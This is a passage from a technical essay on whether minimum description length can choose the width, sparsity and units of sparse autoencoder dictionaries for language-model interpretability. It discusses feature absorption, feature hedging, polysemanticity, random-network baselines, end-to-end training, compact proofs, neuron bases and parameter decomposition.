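| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
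| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

Each increase in width lowers the error and lengthens the description, so each of the eight widths gives the shortest acceptable description for some error tolerance. The criterion selects the narrowest if an error of 2.72 is acceptable and the widest if the error can be no higher than 1.14. All eight had the same sparsity penalty, and a search over several penalties for each width would probably eliminate some of them. But in this set, changing the tolerance alone can change the selected width by a factor of 128.

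The correlations between concepts, and how their strengths vary, are the only determinants of granularity that belong to the activations, and even they change with the text that the network reads. They matter a good deal, since a change in correlation reversed the result for A and B. But they determine the granularity only once somebody has decided which dependencies the code may use and how much error to accept. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task. Someone who minimizes description length is in a similar position, because the task is also the most sensible basis for deciding how much error to accept.

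## Can the shortest description mix unrelated concepts?

A dictionary can also fail by combining separate concepts in one latent. Barlow worried about this in compact codes generally, and researchers have since found specific forms of it in sparse autoencoders. In several of these forms, the mixed latents give a shorter description than the unmixed ones, so a search for the shortest description can select the mixture.

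### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of the word "short", which starts with S. The natural dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short", and both fire on this word. A sparser dictionary adds the "starts with S" direction to the vector of the "short" latent and keeps the general latent off whenever the "short" latent fires. The reconstruction is the same but uses one active latent instead of two.

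They first produced the effect on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could fire only when another did, the autoencoder learned an absorbed pair for those two but still recovered the other two.

"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word. It compared linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from an activation) trained on the model with latents from the Gemma Scope dictionaries. In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S words it finds, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", and latent 1085, which responds to variants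 of that word, fired instead.

The vector of latent 1085 points only slightly in the probe's S direction. Its cosine similarity is 0.12, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from its vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter from a latent that appears to represent only the word "short".

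Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a dominant effect. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) that absorption also spoils the hierarchies that current autoencoders learn from visual data.

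Absorption shortens the description if the sender codes each latent separately. An absorbed pair fires in the same pattern as the flat dictionary of birds and other animals, which took fewer bits than separate "animal" and "bird" latents. Counting the decoder makes no difference because the natural and absorbed dictionaries both have two vectors, and a stricter tolerance doesn't help because both are exact. If the sender transmits a list of active latents, absorption removes one entry whenever a bird appears, which saves 21 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 latents at 7 bits per value. The natural pair has the shorter description only if the code can use the general latent to predict the specific one, as in the tree code that Ayonrinde and colleagues allow.

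### Too few latents, or too few active ones

Absorption happens when the dictionary has room for both concepts. If it has room for only one, it can mix them in a different way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on data with two features, the second of which fired only when the first did. A latent for the first feature alone would be best for a reader, but the latent's vector also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large. When the two features were negatively correlated, the component was negative. In both cases, the mixture gives a lower average reconstruction error than leaving the second feature out.

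They call this feature hedging, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. To measure it in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 latents to trained dictionaries, continued the training, and checked whether the old vectors moved along the directions of the new ones. The old vectors moved most at widths of about 4,000 and below, but they still moved more than chance would produce at 65,536, the largest width tested. So narrowing the dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging.

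Setting L0 too low has a similar effect even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five features, with two present on average and one of the five correlated with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. When they started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the correlated feature.

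In a larger version with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there will move away from it.

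These numbers show which dictionary has the shorter description at a given error. If the tolerance is 2.73, the mixed dictionary meets it with five active latents, while the true dictionary needs more. The two have the same width, so by the usual formula the mixed one has the shorter description. This advantage disappears when the tolerance is close to zero, because five active latents are no longer enough and the autoencoder with the right L0 recovers the true features. Hedging from a low L0 therefore results partly from accepting too much error, whereas absorption occurs even when there is no error.

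For real models, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the dictionary vectors overlap, since vectors that mix in the same features are more similar. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected known concepts best near that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. At a width of 32,768 and 7 bits per value, 200 active latents take 4,400 bits per token and 100 take 2,200, so the more interpretable description may be much longer than the ones in common use. The estimate is rough. For one of the Gemma layers, the overlap is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

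They also point out that description length cannot select L0 for a given width, because Ayonrinde and colleagues' method compares autoencoders with about the same error, and changing L0 at a fixed width normally changes the error.

A better encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested autoencoders on large artificial data sets with correlated and nested features. One type, which uses a more powerful search to choose its active latents, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features.

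A related calculation gives the point at which merging starts to pay. In *HiPACE* (2026), a dictionary can represent several kinds of fruit separately or keep only the direction they share. (The paper also calls the second outcome absorption, but here it is the specific latents that disappear.) If $k$ kinds are present at once and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, merging costs less when the sparsity weight exceeds

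$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Replacing $k$ latents with one saves $\lambda(k-1)$, but losing the differences between them adds $\alpha^2 k$ to the error. With two kinds and $\alpha = 0.5$, the single latent gives the shorter description when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. The more weight a researcher puts on sparsity relative to error, the larger the differences that the shortest description leaves out.

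### How much do unmixed latents cost?

Mencattini and colleagues try to put these effects into one theory, in which mixing is a third quantity alongside rate and distortion. They assume that every activation is a sum of true concept directions,

$$x = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} c_\ell v_\ell, \qquad c_\ell \in \{0,1\},$$

where $c_\ell$ says whether concept $\ell$ is present. A probability distribution over the lists $c$ determines which concepts occur together. If the dictionary vectors are $d_1, \dots, d_m$, its polysemanticity is

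$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A vector parallel to one concept adds nothing to this sum. A vector halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each, so it contributes 1/2. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, and the distortion $D$ is the mean squared error.

Let $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ be the lowest rate of any dictionary whose distortion is at most $D_0$ and whose polysemanticity is at most $P_0$. By the monotonicity theorem, lowering $P_0$ can never reduce $R^*$ or, at a fixed rate, the minimum distortion. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, and removing options cannot lower a minimum.

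The theorem holds under such general conditions that it reveals little about polysemanticity. It would still be true if $P$ measured any other property of a dictionary, such as its average vector length. It also allows the penalty for a stricter limit to be zero, which Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge happens for some data.

To find the size of the cost, they add assumptions. The concept directions are perpendicular, and each latent writes a plain sum of one or more concepts. A monosemantic dictionary, with $P = 0$, then satisfies

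$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0,$$

where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. The reason is that each active latent rebuilds exactly one concept that is present, which removes one unit of squared error. (A latent that fires for an absent concept or repeats another latent only adds to the rate or the error, so they leave such dictionaries out.) If inputs contain three concepts on average and the dictionary uses two active latents, the error is exactly 1.

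A dictionary with mixed latents can do better than this, because one latent may remove two units of error. Suppose that a mixed dictionary reaches an error of 0.5 with two active latents. A monosemantic dictionary can match that error only with at least $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ active latents. In general, if $\delta$ is the largest error of any monosemantic dictionary that does at least as well as the mixed one, the required rate is

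$$R \ge \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0 - \delta.$$

This is more than the mixed dictionary's rate limit, but the theorem already assumes that no monosemantic dictionary within the limit reaches the same error, so it contributes only the amount.

### When does mixing pay?

Mencattini and colleagues work this out for three concepts and a dictionary with only two latents. Call the concepts A, B and C, and suppose that the best monosemantic dictionary represents B and C. An alternative is to keep C but replace the latent for B with one that writes A and B together whenever both are present. If two latents may be active at once, the alternative has a lower error when

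$$p_{AB} + p_{ABC} > p_B + p_{BC},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A and B are present and C is not, and so on. The left-hand side is how often B occurs with A, and the right-hand side is how often B occurs without it. So mixing pays if A accompanies B more than half the time.

They emphasize that what matters is how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. This is strictly true, because two independent concepts that are each present most of the time also meet the condition. But a rare concept A can accompany B more than half the time only if the two are strongly correlated. So for sparse concepts, their explanation is nearly the same as the older one based on correlation.

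They also conclude that narrow dictionaries can favor splitting, with one latent for "A and B" and another for B alone. This can happen when only one latent may be active. When two may be active, splitting is favored only under some further pressure toward sparsity, because separate latents for A and B reconstruct everything the split pair does, and also A when it occurs by itself. Till (2024) had described such a case in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find True Features*, with two common concepts, one rare one, and room for three latents. If the sparsity penalty is large enough, the third latent represents the combination of the common concepts, and the rare concept gets no latent.

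Mencattini and colleagues ran an experiment on data they generated from 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present on average. They trained autoencoders with 1 to 8 active latents and a polysemanticity penalty that ranged from 0 to 100, using seven random seeds. Stricter limits on polysemanticity raised the error at a given rate and the rate at a given error.

This result supports the general direction of the theory but doesn't test its formulas. Twenty directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 6 dimensions, so the identity and the bound on the rate do not apply to these data. For the best possible dictionaries, the monotonicity theorem already rules out the opposite result. The experiment's main contribution is to show that the penalty isn't zero in this setting for autoencoders that people can train in practice.

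Mencattini and colleagues conclude that only different training data, not a better architecture or optimizer, can reduce polysemanticity without a tradeoff. That follows only for dictionaries that are already optimal. Trained dictionaries may be far from any optimum, as Plascencia showed with 200 autoencoders, so all three quantities could still improve at once.

### Testing interpretability scores

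Nobody knows the true concept directions in a real model, so researchers can't calculate $P$ and use substitute measures instead. Mencattini and colleagues propose checking these measures on pairs of autoencoders. In each pair, the first autoencoder has a lower rate or a lower error than the second, and neither quantity is higher. The first meets stricter limits, so they expect a valid measure to rate it at least as polysemantic as the second. A measure's violation rate is the share of pairs it puts in the opposite order, and a random measure would have a violation rate of one half.

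They applied the check to nine scores from *SAEBench* (2025), a public collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. They mention both Gemma and GPT-2 in their introduction but report results only for Gemma. The table shows four of the nine scores, for autoencoders that keep the $k$ largest latents (TopK) and for those with an ordinary ReLU.

| Score | Violation rate, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU |
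|---|---:|---:|
| Automated explanations | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The score with the most violations, which uses a language model to explain latents and judge the explanations, also takes the most resources to compute. No score clearly passes on both types, and Mencattini and colleagues suggest that scores based on language models may be unreliable measures of polysemanticity.

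The check is less conclusive than it looks because the theorem applies to the best possible dictionaries under each limit, while the pairs consist of individual trained ones. Two autoencoders on the same trade-off curve don't form a pair, because the one with the lower rate has the higher error. In every pair, the second autoencoder is worse on rate, error or both, and better on neither, perhaps because it is narrower or did not train as well. The theorem allows such an autoencoder to be more polysemantic too, and the L0 results make this likely, since too many active latents also produce mixtures. A high violation rate may therefore mean either that the score is wrong or that the better autoencoders in these pairs really are easier to interpret.

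### Two concepts that always occur together

The theory of Mencattini and colleagues measures the rate by counting active latents. Measuring it in bits would hardly change the result at a fixed width, because the formula $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ is then proportional to $L_0$. If the width is free, the dictionary could have a latent for every concept, and the result can depend on the code, as it did in the two-concept model with partial overlap. But in one case every code gives the same result.

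Suppose that A and B are each present at 10% of positions, and always at the same ones. A monosemantic dictionary has two latents, with vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. It has a rate of 0.2 and no error, as the identity requires. A mixed dictionary has one latent, with the vector $v_A + v_B$. It also has no error, but its rate is 0.1 and its polysemanticity is 1/2. If the sender codes each latent separately, the two dictionaries take

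$$2h(0.1) = 0.938 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(0.1) = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

per position. With a list of indices, the mixed dictionary also takes half as many bits. With the best joint code, both take 0.469 bits, since only two patterns ever occur, but the monosemantic dictionary needs an extra vector in the decoder. In a model of GPT-2's size that is another 5,376 bits.

The criterion doesn't penalize the mixed latent. Independent additivity, the requirement that a reader can understand latents one at a time, also allows it, because its vector adds to the reconstruction in the same way whatever else is active. A tighter tolerance or more data doesn't rule it out either. So if A and B are unrelated in meaning, the shortest description has a polysemantic latent, and reading that latent as a single concept would be wrong.

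A good reply to this objection is that the activations don't contain the distinction between the two concepts. Every activation in the example is either zero or the vector $u = v_A + v_B$. Infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to $u$, and each pair reproduces the data as well as $v_A$ and $v_B$ do. The activations alone therefore give no basis for choosing one pair over another, or for dividing $u$ at all. Shi and colleagues make the general point that accurate reconstruction cannot distinguish between different latent explanations of the same data. The objection depends on the assumption that somebody already knows the true concepts.

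Mathematical results on recovering dictionaries exclude this case by assumption. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two autoencoders with low error must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same active latents. One condition is that no two dictionary elements always occur together. More precisely, each element must have some chance of being the only one that two random inputs share.

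This condition also fails for strict hierarchies, so the reply applies to absorption too. Two inputs that share "short" also share "starts with S". If features are either on or off, the data contain the S direction alone and the sum of the S direction and the "short" direction, but never the "short" direction alone. The natural pair and the absorbed pair both reproduce these data exactly, so the activations don't determine which pair is right.

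However, the reply doesn't apply to every mixture. In the experiments where L0 was too low, the features do occur apart, and an autoencoder with the right L0 recovers them from the same kind of data. Variation in strength can also reveal the parts. If A and B always occur together but their strengths vary independently, the activations spread over a wedge, and one latent can't reproduce them. If each concept is sometimes much weaker than the other, the edges of the wedge lie close to $v_A$ and $v_B$.

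When the activations can't show whether A and B are separate, other evidence is needed. Different text might contain A without B, or the network's later layers might use the two directions separately. Chanin and colleagues had the second kind of evidence for "short". They found the S direction with a probe trained on labeled words, and removing that direction from latent 1085 removed the latent's effect on the model's answer. This experiment used labels and the network's computation, neither of which enters a description length for activations.

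## Does a short description of activations describe the network or its data?

A network's activations depend on both its weights and its input text. If the text has regularities of its own, the activations inherit some of them, so a dictionary may compress the activations well more because of the text than because of anything the network has learned. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) raises this worry about sparse autoencoders in general.

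### The text is a shorter description

Once the weights are fixed, the text determines every activation exactly. A sender could therefore transmit the network once and then send only the text, and the receiver would run the network to get the activations. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token takes at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, compared with 1,405 bits for the sparse dictionary.

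The sender also has to transmit the network. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. Over a billion tokens, this adds only 4 bits per token. Even with the network included, the text code is shorter than the dictionary code after about 3 million tokens. The text code also reproduces the activations exactly, while the autoencoder leaves 7% of the variance unexplained. One message gives the activations of every layer, while each layer normally needs its own dictionary.

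The tokens can be made cheaper still, because GPT-2 is itself a predictor of text and the sender can give short code words to the tokens it considers likely. Braun and colleagues report a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small on their evaluation text, which corresponds to about 4.5 bits per token. (The one-hot code that Ayonrinde and colleagues considered is so much longer because it repeats the whole context at every position.)

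The text code is useless as an interpretation because the receiver ends up with the same unexplained network. Independent additivity excludes it, since what one token contributes to an activation depends on the tokens before it. The criterion therefore selects the shortest description of the activations only among codes with additive decoders, a class researchers chose because people can read such codes. Comparing two dictionaries within that class can still be informative. But compressing the activations is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's units, because a code with no units compresses them about seventy times better.

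With fixed weights, the activations can't contain more information than the text does, so whatever varies in the latents from one token to the next is information about the text. The network arranges this information, for example by giving some properties of the text their own directions. One can test how much the learned arrangement matters by using an untrained network instead.

### Autoencoders on random networks

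Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. One version used the weights from before training. In another, they redrew every weight matrix from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. A third was the same except that it kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they also gave the trained network a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

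All the autoencoders in the main experiments had 32 active latents and a width of 64 times the dimension of the activations. As in Cho and colleagues' experiment, a language model explained latents and then tested the explanations on examples. It did this for 100 latents chosen at random from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the explanations' scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for trained and randomized networks.

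Heap and colleagues didn't calculate description lengths, but their design nearly determines them. In the largest Pythia model, activations have 4,096 dimensions, and every dictionary has 64 times as many latents, or 262,144. Each token is described by 32 active latents. If each takes 7 bits for its value and 18 bits to identify it, the usual formula gives $32 \times (7 + 18) = 800$ bits per token for both the trained network and the random one. Where the reconstruction errors are also similar, the criterion can't distinguish the two networks.

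Why would a random network have activations that are so easy to compress? Part of the answer is simple algebra. Suppose that the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, $x = Mz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is the sparse list and the columns of $M$ are the directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WM)z + W\,\text{noise}.$$

If a linear layer $W$ acts on activations $Mz$, where $z$ is a sparse list, the directions change from $M$ to $WM$, but $z$ and the number of bits needed to encode it stay the same. Real layers are nonlinear, and a random nonlinear network may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs for Gaussian inputs were nearly as easy to code sparsely as the outputs for sparse inputs. Word vectors also became easier to code sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and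 colleagues leave open whether preserving the data's sparsity or adding sparsity matters more in random language models.

Other studies have found differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. This fits the Pythia results fairly well, because the scores for randomized networks were relatively low in the smallest models and caught up with those for trained networks as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case because many of its concepts are rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

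They also found a difference between trained and random language models in what the latents respond to. For each latent, they measured the entropy of its activation's distribution over tokens in the examples that activate it most. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomized models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens.

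Heap and colleagues conclude that good average scores don't show that an autoencoder has found learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They also allow that an autoencoder on a random network may be correct, since passing on the sparse structure of the input is a simple kind of computation. I think description length can likewise be a good measure of structure in activations without showing whether training put it there.

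### Measuring error at the network's output

One response is to change what the description has to preserve. Braun and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into the network, let the remaining layers run, and compare the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$. Their end-to-end autoencoder minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\phi$ sets the weight of sparsity. The network's own weights stay fixed. The loss has no term for the error in the activations themselves.

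However, the rebuilt activations could lead to the right predictions by a route the network doesn't normally use. A variant therefore also penalizes squared error in the activations of all later layers, though still not in the layer where the autoencoder sits.

The main experiments used layer 6 of GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 46,080 latents, many of which never fired after training. The table compares three autoencoders that degrade the model's predictions by similar amounts. Its right-hand column gives $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, where $B = 7$ and $D$ counts only the live latents.

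| What training preserves | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss | Bits per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 1,504 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 589 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 768 |

If 7 bits per value are enough for all three, the end-to-end description is 61% shorter than the ordinary one. Much of the ordinary description therefore seems to encode details that the predictions don't need. Braun and colleagues found one such detail, a specific direction that the ordinary autoencoder reproduced faithfully and the variant left out, with little functional effect. Enlarging the ordinary dictionary or doubling its training data didn't noticeably close the gap.

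Vectors in the ordinary dictionary also lie closer to their nearest neighbors than those in the end-to-end dictionary, which suggests more feature splitting. The average cosine similarity between nearest neighbors is 0.166 higher than in the end-to-end dictionary, but only 0.04 higher than in the variant.

But the purely end-to-end autoencoder, which gave the shortest of the three descriptions, was also the least faithful to the network's intermediate computation. Its errors in later layers were much larger than the ordinary autoencoder's, and its features weren't robust to a change of random seed. The variant's description was 179 bits longer, but its errors in the last layers were nearly the same as the ordinary autoencoder's. The extra length seems reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network reaches its predictions.

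Features found by end-to-end training still depend on the data. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behavior on the training distribution, so a mechanism that this text rarely triggers matters little by their definition. The text code also remains shorter, since the text determines both the activations and the predictions. An end-to-end autoencoder could also be trained on a random network, which still makes predictions, however bad. That would be a useful baseline for how much of the saving depends on the network's training.

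### Shortening a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, move further from the original criterion by shortening a proof that the network performs well, rather than a message about its activations. The proof consists of a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and an argument that the bound is valid. They measure the proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

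Their networks are tiny transformers with one layer and one attention head, the component that lets a position take in information from other positions. Each network receives four integers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 such networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They worked out how one network solves the task, then checked that the others do the same. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

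A brute-force proof runs the network on every one of the $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A shorter proof splits the network into its separate paths and checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so they don't have to check all of these sequences.

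| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the lost points measure only how loose the proof is. This tradeoff resembles a rate–distortion curve, with proof length as the rate and looseness as the distortion. Somebody still has to decide how loose a bound is acceptable, since an empty proof is the shortest but gives a guarantee of zero.

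The text code gave the shortest description of the activations by running the network on each input, but that is the longest way to prove something about them. A short proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the weights work. Gross and colleagues tested this on 102 proof strategies by measuring how many dimensions of the network's behavior each one leaves unexplained. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, about $2^{13}$ for the sub-cubic proof compared with $2^{30}$ for brute force.

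The difficulty is structureless noise, meaning the parts of the network that the interpretation doesn't explain. A proof must assume the worst about these parts. In these networks, the matrix that controls attention is almost entirely one simple component, about 620 times stronger than the next. The other components hardly affect the real accuracy, but their worst possible combination greatly lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. Such worst cases compound with more layers, so it is doubtful that the method can give useful bounds for a language model.

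Compact proofs also don't yet select features. They could be used to compare two decompositions by checking which allows a shorter proof of the same bound, but the experiments compared proof strategies for one known algorithm. The result also still depends on the data, because the theorem concerns average accuracy over a stated distribution, here all sequences with equal probability. For a language model, somebody would have to choose which texts to include and how to weight them.

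### Are neurons already a short vocabulary?

Unlike neurons, a learned dictionary is not part of the network, so the sender has to transmit it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out that each MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along. An MLP layer is thus already a dictionary with a linear decoder, and it needs no further training or labels. If few neurons matter on each token, they might give a short description.

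Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. At equal sparsity, neurons would have the shorter message, because there are fewer of them to choose from. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so an index takes 11.6 bits, compared with 14.6 for a dictionary of 25,000 latents. (Neuron activations can be negative, which takes back one bit for the sign.)

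The counts in the reply by inneratom-ai are less encouraging, since a rough calculation from them suggests that neurons make the description longer. Keeping the rise in loss to 2.9% in the largest Gemma 3 model takes about 286,000 neurons per token, or 21.5% of the total. That is about 4,600 neurons in each of the 62 layers, while the output of each MLP layer has only 5,376 numbers. At 8 bits per value, describing the neurons takes about 53,000 bits per layer: 37,000 for their values and 16,000 to specify which ones are active. Sending the raw output at the same precision takes 43,000 bits. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it takes about 780 neurons per layer to describe an output of 640 numbers.

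These figures come from a strict test that switches off the weak neurons of all layers together, so they can't be compared directly with figures for an autoencoder at one layer. Neurons also look much sparser in the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. By inneratom-ai's count, the model needs 12% of the neurons in the groups it uses, or about 550 per layer, so neurons may well be a compact code there.

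None of the late-2026 papers that defend neurons measures description length. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have one main job. Tigges and colleagues call neurons "concisely describable", meaning that a short description in words captures what a neuron does. With such descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy, against random text, whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This sense of conciseness is arguably closer to what a reader wants than a count of bits, but it concerns the length of one neuron's explanation, not how many neurons a token needs.

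In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap instead measure what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in prompts about password cracking, for the tool John the Ripper, and in prompts about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one explanation might apply at many layers. That could shorten a description of the whole network, but they didn't calculate its length.

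Neurons also don't settle how finely features should be divided. Cammarata trained versions of an image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons were readable at every size but covered coarser concepts in the smaller models. One car neuron in a small model corresponds to neurons for many specific kinds of car in a large one. The number of neurons is a design choice, like the width of a dictionary, but the network computes with its neurons and would work the same without a dictionary.

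testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the neuron results depend on and suggests testing gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. inneratom-ai found that in mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens sent to its group. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from sorting the text. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the sorting depends much less on the token itself.

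Neurons may also be the right units for only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. In that case, neurons could describe what the MLP layers compute, but the activations that pass between layers would still need a dictionary. Linsefors also notes that a decomposition of a model's weights found fewer live components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, so a smaller set of units may be enough even there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed that decomposition because they find it hard to relate descriptions of activations to the parameters that do the computing.

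## Can the criterion be applied to a network's weights?

A dictionary of latents describes what is present at a layer, but not which weights produced it or which weights will use it. Since January 2025, a group of researchers, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, has applied the criterion to the weights in three successive methods. Each method looks for simple pieces of the weights, of which the network needs only a few on any one input. Such pieces give short descriptions but may have nothing to do with how the network computes, so the researchers had to add a separate requirement to tie them to the network.

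### Mechanisms defined by description length

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One component should then hold all of those weights. Removing it should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

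Braun and colleagues define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behavior per data point, averaged over the training data. A neuron-by-neuron account would be accurate but unnecessarily long. If the network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input, the description for that input can leave out the rest.

The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, $uv^\top$, in a single layer. It measures the input along one direction, $v$, and writes the result along another, $u$. As with latents, the sender transmits an index ($\log_2 C$ bits) and a value ($\alpha$ bits) for each rank-one component that affects the output. Some mechanisms may need several directions or several layers, so the general formula multiplies $\alpha$ by the component's total rank:

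$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

Two rank-one pieces that always act together take $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits as separate components and $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ as one. If they act together only part of the time, merging them still saves some indices, but the sender sometimes has to describe an inactive piece. $\alpha$ determines which effect is larger. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges into one component, the whole network. As $\alpha$ grows, the components shrink to rank one, except that pieces that always act together stay merged. $\alpha$ enters the derivation as a number of bits, but Braun and colleagues treat it as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition, so the definition leaves granularity as a free choice.

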